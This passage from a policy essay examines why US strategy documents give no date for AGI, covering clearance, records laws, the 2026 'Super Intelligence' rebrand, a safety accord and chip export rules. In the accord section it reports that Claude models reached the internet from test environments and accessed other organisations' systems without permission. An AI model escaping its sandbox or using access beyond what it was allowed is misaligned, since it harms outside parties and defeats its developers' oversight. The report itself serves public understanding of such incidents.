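Clearance can delete most dated forecasts and keep most vague ones, even if nobody wants to hide anything. If 20 offices must each approve a sentence, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of objecting to "AGI will probably arrive by 2030", the sentence has about a 12 per cent chance of approval (0.9^20). If each office's chance of objecting to "AI may continue to become more powerful" is only 1 per cent, that sentence has about an 82 per cent chance of approval.

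Ball's plan did not go through a process like that. A forecast of AGI would most naturally have gone in the introduction, which no agency had to clear. Only White House offices reviewed it in full, and with three such offices the forecast would have a 73 per cent chance of surviving. The real chance was probably lower, because David Sacks, who signed the introduction along with others, thought people were exaggerating AGI. But if his view had kept the forecast out, the cause would have been a disagreement among a few senior people rather than gradual weakening through edits by dozens of agencies.

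Ball also told Frazier and colleagues that nothing he "deeply, deeply cared about and pushed for" had failed to make it into the plan. This is good evidence that clearance did not remove a forecast he had fought for, but it is not evidence about any forecast he never proposed. He was also speaking on his last day in the job, and he said he could not reveal his colleagues' side of the discussions. Almost a year later, he told The Cognitive Revolution that he regretted losing detailed case studies of AI in hospitals and veterans' health care, a subject he had been passionate about. He blamed a lack of time, not an agency's objection.

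Clearance is not always thorough. Ball recalled receiving memos that contained a policy recommendation but no background, with two hours to clear it. He took this as proof that the "deep state" of career officials was real. A reviewer with that deadline may let a bold sentence in a forecast through unread, or may cut it for lack of time to check it.

Two other people who have worked in government support Ball's point that drafting a document gives a person power. Tom Kalil, the second-ranking official at OSTP under President Obama, wrote his working principles on his office whiteboard, according to Statecraft. One was "Own the paper", because whoever owns a project's documents is in charge of the project. Alan Rozenshtein, a *Scaling Laws* host and former Justice Department lawyer, joked that he had learned in government that it helps to own the Google Doc. Neither discussed what happens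 to a forecast, so Ball's account of that has no independent confirmation.

It may not describe the Biden memorandum well either. Ball had heard that the National Security Council staff ran most of the important policy processes under Biden, with far more people than OSTP had in 2025. The memorandum also gave agencies orders and deadlines, so they had more reason to fight over its text than over a list of recommendations. Clearance could therefore have been more likely to remove a forecast in 2024 than in 2025.

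### Forecasts that nobody writes down

Many forecasts probably never reach a draft. Ball said that White House staff have to keep to "the bounds of things that have been agreed to by the West Wing". He said that a staff member who tried out ideas in public, as Ball himself liked to do, would cause a series of incidents and probably lose the job. He thought this limit was proper and that every administration had it. So an official with a firm date for AGI could not announce it unless senior people had already agreed on a date, and in 2025 they clearly had not.

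The selection starts at hiring. Ball said the office that vets appointees asked questions to test whether candidates could predict what position the president would take on an issue and argue convincingly for that prediction. Someone good at this will leave out a sentence the president would dislike, so nobody has to delete it and no earlier draft will show that it was considered.

The most senior officials also have little use for an AGI date several years away. Ball said the White House chief of staff looks about ten days ahead and that anything later is "impossibly far away". They may not read the strategies either. Ball said in 2026 that civil servants and junior political staff had read the Action Plan and were carrying it out, while cabinet secretaries mostly reacted to events.

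Records laws discourage officials from writing things down at all. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets the public request government records, including emails, and Ball said it strongly affects what federal employees "do and do not say". He told 80,000 Hours that young staff members all ask AI systems for advice, often through personal accounts to keep the exchanges out of official records. If officials are that careful about questions to a chatbot, they are unlikely to email a colleague that there is a 70 per cent chance of AGI by 2028, even though a dated private note like that would best reveal what they believe.

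### Writing for readers who are not ready

Ball told 80,000 Hours that in his earlier public writing on open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and run, he had made arguments suited to the "locally optimal discursive environment". He agreed when Wiblin translated this as saying "things that make sense to people". He had mostly argued that open models help innovation and spread the technology. He believed this, but his deeper motive was a fear that a few AI companies would become too powerful. The remark shows that he will lead with the argument his readers are most likely to accept, but it is not evidence about how he wrote the Action Plan.

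Ball's June 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution is evidence about that. He said he had written the plan both for Washington as it was in 2025 and for the same people in the near future, when they would be "30% more AGI pilled", and later 50 per cent. He hoped they would then reread the plan and understand it differently.

Ball gave the example of the plan's oblique reference to the military taking over the country's data centres in a national emergency and linking them together. He associated this idea with Leopold Aschenbrenner, a writer known for predicting AGI by about 2027, and said the plan put it in "sufficiently mundane language" that it did not stand out. He also wished the plan had been more explicit that "we are really talking about generalist agents that can do all kinds of stuff".

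This is stronger evidence than anything in Ball's earlier interviews that documents understate what officials believe. The plan's main writer expected more capable systems than the text describes, and he knew that its readers were not thinking about them yet. But he did not say that he had wanted to include a date. He was also about to join OpenAI when he said this, and AI had advanced quickly that year. It is flattering to have written a document that only makes sense later. Ball conceded that critics could call it "five-dimensional chess" and said he had not intended anything so elaborate.

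He gave two reasons why the plan has so little on how to govern AI if it becomes dangerous. One was a "tough Overton window within the admin at the time", meaning that few of his colleagues considered such proposals respectable. The other was that these rules belong in legislation, while the plan covered only what the executive branch could do by itself. He was explaining the lack of governance proposals, but the first reason would apply at least as strongly to a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

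Ball had already seen readers react badly to a few words that sound like science fiction. He told 80,000 Hours that the requirement for a way to shut a model down enraged many opponents of SB 1047, the California bill, because it made them think of rogue AI. He thought legislators could often avoid such wording and still get most of what they wanted. The Action Plan drew a milder reaction with its introduction, which mentions AI that can decipher ancient scrolls once thought unreadable. Some prominent people on the right called this utopian, though AI had already done it about 18 months earlier. If readers found that hard to believe, a sentence about AGI by 2030 could easily have distracted them from the rest of the plan.

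### Six explanations and what each predicts

At least six explanations could account for why a document gives no date for AGI but an official who worked on it later gives one. The explanations have different testable implications, so evidence could in principle distinguish between them.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Biden memorandum (2024) | Action Plan (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in clearance | Early drafts contain a forecast that later ones lack; classified texts have none either | Possible | Poor fit |
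| Higher standard of proof | Drafters considered a forecast and found it too uncertain to publish | Good fit | Partial fit |
| Political audience | The text expresses the same expectation in milder words | Partial fit | Good fit |
| Secrecy | Classified texts contain a dated forecast | Unknown | Unknown |
| Changed beliefs | Notes from before publication give a later date | Possible for Buchanan, poor for Sullivan | Poor fit |
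| Selection of who speaks | Colleagues who worked on the text but give fewer interviews expect AGI later | Good fit | Partial fit |

**A higher standard of proof** fits the memorandum well because Sullivan described the experts' disagreement on the day it came out and has refused to settle on a date ever since. It also matches what Ball told 80,000 Hours, that he did not blame anyone for predicting badly but did blame people who built bad predictions into public policy and made everyone else live with them. He applied a similar standard when he dropped the plan's section on agriculture because he had too few proposals in which he felt "high conviction". The explanation fits the plan only partly, though, because its unqualified promise about jobs did not meet that standard.

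A change in beliefs could explain Buchanan's case, since nobody has established what he expected in October 2024. It does not explain Ball's, because he forecast superintelligence only two months after the plan came out. In 2026 he said that little about AI's development had surprised him, though the popularity of coding agents had. He had expected models with "scary cyber capabilities" in late 2025 or early 2026, and said he had predicted much of this publicly, which can be checked.

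**Selection of who speaks** may explain only part of the gap between officials' statements and government documents. The size of that gap depends on which official one compares with the document. The Action Plan looks evasive beside Ball's interviews but quite natural beside Sacks's posts. Sacks and Krishnan also spoke publicly, so the gap can't be explained simply by believers talking while sceptics kept quiet. Under Biden, however, the adviser with the boldest forecast was also the one who sought out journalists to discuss AGI.

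**Secrecy** is the hardest to test, and a forecast in the memorandum's classified annex would not prove it. Ball told Statecraft that officials sometimes classify a discussion to keep people out of the room, since only those with the right clearance and a secure place to read can take part. A classified text may therefore have fewer reviewers. In the earlier calculation, cutting the number of offices from 20 to five would raise a forecast's chance of survival from 12 per cent to 59 per cent. A date could appear in the annex because drafters wanted to hide it from the public, or because fewer colleagues were there to object. Ball did say that agencies are carrying out parts of the Action Plan in classified settings, but secret work on military AI does not show that a secret forecast exists.

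These explanations can also all be true at once. A drafter might doubt a date, expect colleagues to mock it and know that the president's staff had not agreed on one, and any one of these would be reason enough to leave it out. The European Commission's AI Continent plan mentions AGI, so only the missing year needs explaining.

### Records that could settle it

Successive drafts would be the most useful evidence. If an early draft of the memorandum's opening section gave a year and a later one did not, the comments in between might show who removed it and why. "We cannot support this" would suggest concern about the standard of proof, "this will become the headline" about the political audience, and "move to the annex" about secrecy. If no draft gave a year, it was not removed during clearance, but the drafters could still have left it out for any of the other reasons.

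The key comparison for the Action Plan is between the draft of late April or early May and the published text. Ball understood that the Presidential Records Act prevented his office from using Google Docs, so colleagues sent him separate Word files and he merged them by hand. If those files survive, they should show which changes each office asked for.

The Presidential Records Act of 1978 makes White House papers public property and places them in the National Archives. According to the Biden Presidential Library's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the public can request Biden White House papers under FOIA from 20 January 2030, though the library may open some earlier. By then Trump's term will have been over for a year, and people will know whether something like AGI arrived during it, as Buchanan predicted. The papers could still show whether Buchanan expected that in 2024.

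The most relevant papers may take longer to be released. According to the watchdog group American Oversight, a departing president can restrict six categories of records for up to 12 years, including properly classified material and confidential advice. The annex and an adviser's candid note about AGI could both qualify, which would keep them closed until January 2037. After that, representatives of the former and current presidents could still object to their release.

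Presidential records on the Action Plan will become available even later. The Trump Presidential Library's *Submit a FOIA Request* says the public can request the current administration's records five years after the National Archives takes custody of them. If the term ends on schedule in January 2029, requests can begin in January 2034.

That date holds only if the Presidential Records Act survives. On 1 April 2026 the Justice Department declared the act unconstitutional and said that the president no longer needs to comply with it. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping* notes that the executive branch customarily treats such opinions as binding. On 20 May Judge John Bates ruled that the White House must keep following the law, as Bloomberg Government's *White House Officials Must Comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026)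 reported. The administration's lawyers went to a federal appeals court on 16 October to argue that papers created in the White House belong to Trump personally (NPR's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026) previewed the hearing). The judges pressed them on the limits of a president's power over such documents, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*. The dispute threatens the Action Plan's papers more than the Biden memorandum's, which the National Archives already holds.

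Researchers can request agencies' own files sooner, because FOIA imposes no five-year wait for them. They could already ask the Commerce Department for the passages that Ball sent it in the spring of 2025, although agencies often withhold drafts and internal advice. Ball did not show agencies the whole plan until the end, so even a full release would probably not include early versions of the introduction, where a forecast would most likely have appeared.

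## "Super Intelligence" as an official American term in autumn 2026

Most of the records that could show how drafters treated AGI will stay closed until the 2030s. In autumn 2026, however, the White House changed the vocabulary of its published documents, and that change can be examined without the closed records. The Action Plan did not mention AGI. Fourteen months later, President Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence", a phrase normally reserved for AI far beyond human ability. If official texts adopted a forecast along with the phrase, officials had begun to publish what some of them say in interviews.

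### From a "hoax" to a safety accord

On 14 September 2026 Trump posted on Truth Social that he was busting the hoax that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World" (post reproduced in RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026)). According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), he also claimed that he was enough of a guardrail against rogue AI and called efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy".

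Trump denied in his post that AI would destroy the world, but he did not deny that it would become very capable. The post is consistent with expecting superintelligence by 2030.

Eight days later Trump announced that official documents would call AI "super intelligence", as Walker (2026) reported in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*. On 29 September he and leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and he also signed an executive order on the new term.

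On 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a running log of statements and filings about the new term, lists the task force's four leaders: the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office, the Pentagon's top research official, and the director of national intelligence. The intelligence director oversees estimates that routinely include probabilities, so the task force could later produce a dated forecast.

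Trump sounded less dismissive in November. In an interview with CBS's 60 Minutes, recorded three days after the midterm elections, he said he did not "mind guardrails" as long as they did not put the country "in a deep second position". On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

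The accord got its first deadlines on 3 December. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the White House said that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Like the 30 to 540 days in the Biden memorandum, these dates are deadlines for tasks, not forecasts of when a more capable kind of AI will arrive.

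### What the accord covers

Trump published the accord on Truth Social as one page of text and one of signatures. As Mascellino (2026) describes it in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it does what its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks.
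2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

"Super Intelligence" is in the accord's title, but these controls apply to "frontier models", an older term for the most advanced models of the day, so the models covered change as the industry advances. Neither Mascellino nor Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, mentions a level of ability that would trigger stricter controls, a year by which anyone expects AI to reach it, or the probability that it will. The nearest thing to a timeline is an acknowledgement that turning the measures into laws or regulations may "eventually" make sense.

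The signatories also agreed that models should not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. Anthropic had already reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. Even a government that expected AI to stop improving the next day would have had reason to sign the accord, so signing it is poor evidence of what a government expected.

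Even those present disagreed about how much more the accord would require. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

Anthropic, one of the signatories, was much blunter with investors. Basu reports that the leaked prospectus for its share offering warned them of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company has a legal reason to list the worst outcomes, since investors may sue over a risk it left out, but the White House had no such reason to describe them in the accord.

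### What the order renames

Trump's Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, websites, reports, policy documents and other texts that are not laws. Agencies also must not "acknowledge the usage" of the old terms where the order applies. Trump set no deadline for the switch, and agencies do not have to change documents they have already issued.

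For now, "Super Intelligence" means what "AI" did. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that the order adopts the definition of AI in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. That definition covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives defined by people, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments.

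The order sets no capability threshold that separates superintelligence from ordinary software, so a spam filter or a program that recommends films arguably qualifies as Super Intelligence under its definition. A machine that chose its own objectives, as some researchers fear a real superintelligence might, fits the wording less well than these programs do. The order left the legal definition of AI unchanged.

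That could change, because Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence, so the proposal was due on 28 November. If the definition covered only systems that outperform the best people in nearly every field, the government would have a threshold but still no forecast of when anyone would cross it. If it repeated the definition of AI, Congress would be voting only on a new name for the same technology.

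### What officials said in the same weeks

Trump defended the new term as more accurate. On 27 October he promised to ban "AI" from all relevant documents "due to its inaccuracy", and on 60 Minutes he said of SI that "it really is super intelligence". Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that on 4 December he said, "It's not artificial, it's super," and added that sometimes "it might be too super" and "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

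Trump uses "Super Intelligence" for everything the government used to call AI. In these remarks he was praising existing technology, and he did not say what it would be able to do in 2028 or 2030. Taken literally, the remarks would mean that superintelligence is already here, which is a bolder claim than any forecast by Buchanan, Ball or von der Leyen.

Trump's officials were no more specific. Kratsios told the UN Security Council on 23 September that further advances offered large opportunities for growth, science and national competitiveness, and argued against new international bodies that might hold back those advances. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said in November that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Neither official's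 statement depends on when AGI arrives.

The people using "superintelligence" in its older sense were mostly in industry. Giella quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warning that superintelligence is coming soon and that leaders must not allow a "handover" of society to AI. Wang found it hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems keep building better AI systems. Wang did not give a date either, but he was predicting something that does not yet exist, while Trump, in the same article, uses the word for products that people already have on their phones.

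### A raised expectation or a new label

Some evidence suggests that the White House may have adopted a stronger term because it had come to expect more from AI. Trump chose the term himself and kept defending it, and on the day he signed the order he said the technology would eclipse the Industrial Revolution. He had also just spent time with executives who expect superintelligence in the full sense. He may well have been more impressed by AI in September 2026 than a year earlier.

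The other reading is that "Super Intelligence" is a label chosen for how it sounds. *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) describes it as part of an effort by Trump and technology executives to change the narrative about AI. On this reading, the term makes it harder to use official texts as evidence of what officials believe, because the government now uses it for both a chatbot and a machine that outperforms every scientist.

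The two readings make different predictions about the texts:

| Feature of the texts | If expectations rose | If it is a label | What the texts show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems the term covers | Only very advanced ones | All AI | All AI |
| Policies that predate the term | Keep their old names | Get the new name too | Some get the new name |
| Forecasts | More of them, or more specific ones | No change | No sign of a change |
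| New duties | Depend on future capabilities | Do not depend on them | Mostly address known risks |

The strongest evidence that "Super Intelligence" is a label is that officials have applied it to old policies. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order refers to a "National Super Intelligence Policy Framework" of March 2026, six months before the order. It also mentions the previous administration's "SI policies", as Inside the Suits noticed. Nobody at the White House thinks that President Biden was regulating superintelligence. Officials use the term as readily for the policies of 2023 as for those of 2026, so it can't express a belief that something changed in between.

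The row on forecasts is weaker evidence, because American documents contained no AGI dates before the order either. The continued absence of dates fits the reading of the term as a label, but it would also fit if the administration's expectations had risen and it still preferred not to publish them.

The texts support reading "Super Intelligence" as a label, but they don't show that expectations stayed the same. Trump might privately expect superintelligence in the full sense by 2028 and have picked the word partly for that reason, but the order would read the same if he had just disliked "artificial". Von der Leyen borrowed a forecast from technology executives in 2025, whereas Trump adopted a word they also use and attached no date to it.

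### The trap for anyone counting words

Since autumn 2026, researchers have not been able to measure the American government's interest in superintelligence by the common method of counting how often its documents mention it.

Suppose a researcher collects 100 federal documents about AI from the year before the order and 100 from the year after, and two documents in each set discuss machines far more capable than people. In the first set, a search for "super intelligence" and its variants finds only those two. If 80 of the other 98 documents in the second set have switched from "AI" to the new term, the same search finds 82. The count is 41 times as high, although the government's interest in superintelligence has not changed. A researcher who searched for "AI" instead could wrongly conclude that the government had lost interest in the whole field.

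On 2 October, Inside the Suits found 45 uses of "AI" and none of "Super Intelligence" on the government's AI.gov page. By 29 October, the page had a new title and no longer contained "AI". Visitors today need an archived copy to see the change.

No single date separates the documents that use "AI" from those that use the new terms. On 5 October the White House home page still carried a promise to "Lead the World in AI", although a statement published on the same site the day before used the new terms seven times and never used "AI". The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, said it was working to update its communications. Giella found that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December, although Trump had called people who avoid the new term "the enemy".

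Dickey (2026) warns in *AI by any other name?* that statutes, state laws and contracts will go on using "AI" while federal agencies write "SI", so organisations will have to manage two vocabularies. Anyone comparing American and European documents will have to do the same, since the order does not bind the EU.

A smaller problem is that NIST has long used "SI" to mean the International System of Units, the modern metric system. A search of its publications that didn't check what "SI" meant would count documents about metric units as evidence of interest in superintelligence.

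A word count can also miss the most important documents. Trump wrote in a June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that advanced AI capabilities "introduce new national security considerations" that agencies must address together. The order uses the old vocabulary, so a search for "super intelligence" would miss it but would find the White House's competition for children to explore "super intelligence".

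The safest approach to any federal document issued since September 2026 is to treat "AI" and "SI" as the same term and read what the document says the systems can do. A keyword search is not enough, because officials no longer have a separate word for superintelligence in the old sense. A reader would notice the Biden administration's instruction to test whether models could build other models, for example, whichever term it used.

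The same problem will affect historians' records requests. A request for all of an agency's 2025 emails that mention "super intelligence" should return a small and revealing set, but the same request for 2027 could return every message about the office chatbot.

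## Whether expectations about AGI changed decisions

Officials' decisions may be better evidence of what they expect from AI than the words they use for it. Someone who sincerely expects AGI within three years should be willing to spend money, forgo exports or annoy allies because of it. In their New York Times Opinion interview, Klein told Buchanan that he seldom saw this. People would tell him that perhaps the most transformative technology in history was two or three years away, but he said "things get a little hazy" when he asked what to do about it. He wondered whether the policy debate was about anything, since nobody could explain what needed doing "except for maybe export chip controls".

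Timothy B. Lee, who used to work for Klein, made the same complaint in his Understanding AI article on the interview. He observed that people often call for the government to take AGI seriously, but that it is unclear what officials should then do.

A commenter in *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, a LessWrong thread that shares its title with Klein's episode, concluded more harshly that the Biden administration could not have grasped the situation. AI companies say openly that they intend to upend the balance of power, the commenter argued, and a government that took this seriously would rush to nationalise them or ban their work. The administration did neither. The commenter doubted the companies' forecasts, but thought that even a 10 per cent chance of superintelligence by 2028 justified drastic action.

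This argument assumes that drastic action would have helped. If the chance is 10 per cent, nationalising the companies is worthwhile only if it prevents a loss more than ten times its cost. Someone who fears extinction will easily accept that it would, but a person who thinks a government project would be just as dangerous, or that Chinese companies would take the lead, could put the chance at 50 per cent and still oppose nationalisation.

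Another participant replied that "the government" is too large and incoherent to know such a thing, although some officials and teams surely understood it. They listed problems that American governments had noticed but handled badly, such as housing rules and nuclear regulation. A feeble response to AGI could therefore come from officials who expected it but were bad at acting on that expectation.

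### Believing a forecast without having a remedy

Buchanan told Klein that it was "entirely intellectually consistent" to conclude from the trends that the technology was coming soon and still have no "14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028. He thought officials should understand what a measure would do before they adopted it.

They also lacked authority. Buchanan had said that protecting workers would need Congress, and the White House could do little to AI companies on its own. After the leading companies promised to test their models for dangers, the administration required them to share the results. Buchanan called this the closest the administration came to regulation, and said some chief executives estimated that complying took one day of employee work.

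A shortage of time also explains some inaction. In the October 2024 memorandum, the administration offered to help AI companies protect their technology, but it left office three months later. The host of Statecraft told Ball that former Biden officials said bluntly that they wished they had developed a stronger sense of the "shot clock", though they meant the president's whole agenda, not AI in particular. Still, officials who expected AGI soon after they left had more reason than most to hurry.

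These excuses are weaker for open models, which anyone can download. Buchanan said that users can easily remove the safeguards, including those against helping to develop a biological weapon. The administration asked for public comments and concluded in a report of about July 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, though it would keep monitoring the risks. Nobody can recall a model once people have copied it, so an official who expected something like AGI within four years had a reason to act before the evidence arrived. Waiting may still have been right, since open models help innovation and those of 2024 were much weaker than AGI. But officials who expected AGI in 2060 would have waited too, so the decision doesn't show that expecting AGI sooner made a difference.

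A rule of thumb that Sullivan described to Labenz helps to explain this record. He identifies concrete risks and opportunities, and thinks the government should act if it can take a step that would help, but not otherwise. Under that rule, a forecast of AGI changes nothing until someone proposes a workable measure in response. The chip controls were such a measure, so they are the best place to look for a decision that a forecast influenced.

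### The chip controls of October 2022

The controls require a licence to send China the most advanced computing chips and some of the equipment for making them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave the official reasons in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It wrote that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military decisions, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and monitor its citizens. It said it would refuse most licence applications for the chips by default.

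When BIS explained the rule's purpose, it described AI as one of the things that make these uses possible and did not mention AGI. It noted China's announced intention to lead the world in AI by 2030, but did not present this as its own forecast. BIS said it was responding to "immediate concerns". It also skipped the usual procedure for emerging technologies, which includes a public comment period, because of the "urgent need" to counter China's actions.

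The export rule includes one dated expectation, the US intelligence community's assessment that China intended to at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. So an export rule can include a dated forecast, at least when intelligence agencies have already published it. The drafters probably had no comparable assessment of AGI to quote.

Buchanan had recommended a speech by Sullivan as a better guide to the controls than the regulations, most likely the one Sullivan gave three weeks before the rule. In that speech, published as *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), Sullivan announced the end of a "sliding scale" under which the United States had tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. He said advanced chips underlie so much else that the country now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". Covington's *US Imposes Additional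 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022) treats the speech as a preview of the rules.

One would expect someone who thinks AGI is near to want the largest possible lead, because every extra month matters if the first country to reach some threshold gains a lasting advantage. A lead of two generations may be enough if AI instead improves steadily and rivals catch up each time.

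But Sullivan did not make this argument or mention AGI. He named computing, biotechnology and clean energy as the families of technology that would matter most in "the coming decade". He listed AI under computing, alongside microelectronics and quantum information systems. He also had a recent success to build on, because export controls had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in its military equipment.

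Sullivan linked the controls to AGI later. In the summer of 2025 he told Labenz that the "original impetus" for the controls was to avoid giving a serious competitor something it could use against the United States. Generative AI and large language models then changed how officials thought about the security advantage at stake and which technologies to restrict. By the time of the interview, he was also defending the controls as an advantage in the race to AGI or superintelligence.

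ChatGPT appeared the month after the rule, so Sullivan's chronology is plausible. He did recall that demonstrations of language models had impressed him early in his time as national security adviser, so he may have had these models in mind in 2022, but that doesn't show that he expected AGI by a particular year.

### Buchanan's account, and who wanted the controls

Buchanan told Klein that the controls were appealing because they used a choke point to slow China down and create space for an American lead. He said the United States would ideally use that lead for safety and coordination, potentially including with China. He called the controls a "robustly good thing that we could do early to buy the space".

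"Buy the space" suggests preparation for an expected event. "Robustly good" describes a measure worth taking in many different futures, so it does not suggest a particular timeline. Both phrases date from 2025. In December 2024, Buchanan declined to say whether his colleagues were thinking about more general AI when they designed the controls.

Buchanan also thought the controls cost Nvidia little. Demand was so high that every advanced AI chip would sell, and the company's shares had risen tenfold since October 2022. Klein objected that losing the Chinese market must reduce Nvidia's sales in the long run. Buchanan accepted the point but thought the trade-off was worthwhile. If he was right that the cost was low, officials did not need a confident forecast about AGI to justify the controls.

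Ball told Statecraft that, according to public accounts and what he had heard privately, White House staff "very heavily influenced" the Biden administration's chip controls. This is second-hand, but it fits ChinaTalk's description of a small White House team that acted early on chips. The people who wanted the controls may not have written the stated reasons for them, which could explain how a belief about AGI might motivate a rule without appearing in its text. Ball's account doesn't show that the staff held such a belief, and the officials who spoke to Axios on background attributed the controls to rivalry with China.

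### The diffusion rule and its withdrawal

A week before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It revised the chip controls and added a control on the weights of certain advanced AI models, which are the numbers a developer obtains by training a model and needed to run it. BIS judged the controls necessary for national security and foreign policy. According to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the purpose was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while letting it reach destinations that accepted security conditions.

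The control on weights is the part that best fits an expectation of fast progress. Better models soon replace old ones, so a stolen model loses much of its value within a year or two. Guarding it matters most if the models of the next few years will be dangerous or decisive. In the same week, Sullivan warned Axios that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe. But a government without that expectation might still refuse to let a rival copy a model that was merely useful for hacking or intelligence work.

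The timetable was less urgent. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the changes and until January 2026 for the rest. On Buchanan's horizon of January 2029, a one-year wait would use a quarter of the remaining time. But companies need time to adjust to complicated rules under any forecast, so the delay is only weak evidence that BIS expected slower progress.

The Trump administration abandoned the rule before the May deadline. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* recounts that BIS announced it would rescind the rule, told its officers not to enforce it and promised a replacement. The Commerce Department objected that the rule would burden American companies and harm relations with other countries, and neither objection depends on when AGI arrives.

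The withdrawal also left an older restriction in place. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that a November 2023 requirement still obliged companies headquartered in China to get a licence for advanced chips, even at sites in other countries. The administration had dropped Biden's system for the rest of the world but kept the core of the policy towards China.

Decisions about where to build the largest data centres depend more on timelines. Labenz asked Sullivan about the deals that Trump had announced with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in 2025. Labenz suggested that if superintelligence might arrive in 2027 or 2028, someone could start a process of AI improving itself at a five-gigawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia, beyond American control. Sullivan strongly agreed that companies should do the most advanced training in the United States. But he gave another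 reason, which would apply even if AGI were decades away: America had once depended on the Middle East for oil and should not come to depend on it for computing power.

### Selling the H20 and H200 to China

In July 2025 the Trump administration decided to let Nvidia sell China the H20, a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market. Sullivan told Labenz soon afterwards that this was his main concern about the administration's AI policy. He said that the Action Plan called for denying China high-end computing power and that the H20 decision did the opposite.

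Trump went further in December and agreed to sales of the much stronger H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put this into effect in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). For the H200 and similar or weaker chips, BIS stopped refusing license applications by default and began reviewing them case by case. It justified the change by citing the need to maintain American "technological superiority" and the security benefits of leading in AI, whereas Sullivan had used the need for a lead to argue for withholding chips.

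BIS attached several conditions:

- American customers must not face delays because of sales to China.
- Shipments of a chip to China and Macau must not exceed half the number that American customers receive.
- Buyers must screen their own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must check the chips' performance before export.

*BIS Export Policy Shift*, a post by Introl, a seller of AI infrastructure services, adds that the sales carry a 25 per cent tariff, which gives the government a financial interest in them.

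The limit on shipments implies a different goal from Sullivan's. He had wanted the biggest lead the country could get, whereas BIS wrote that it wanted to make sure China's computing capabilities "do not exceed" those of the United States. If American customers receive a million H200s, Chinese customers may receive 500,000, or a third of the combined total. American companies can also buy newer chips, so their advantage is larger than these figures suggest.

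This decision is easier to defend if AGI is far away. The sales earn money and may weaken China's motive to build its own chips. Labenz believed the controls would limit China in the short term, but he was less sure they would if AGI had not arrived by 2030, because China might be able to build its own chip industry in about five years.

Chips that China buys in 2026 will probably do most of their work by about 2030. An official who expected AGI by then, and thought the first country to build it would gain a decisive advantage, would have found it hard to justify selling them. The H200 decision is therefore better evidence of what officials expected than the 2022 controls are. It suggests that they expected AGI later or were less convinced that building it first would be decisive, which fits Sacks's view that people were exaggerating AGI.

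There are other explanations. An official could expect AGI by 2028 and believe that the limit on shipments kept the lead large enough. Or the administration may have valued the sale as part of its wider dealings with Beijing, in which case officials need not have considered AGI.

### Remote access in November 2026

A Chinese company that cannot import a chip can rent one in another country. On 15 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule against this. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), said the aim was to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The release calls the hardware "super intelligence (SI) chips", but since Trump's September order that term has only meant AI chips.

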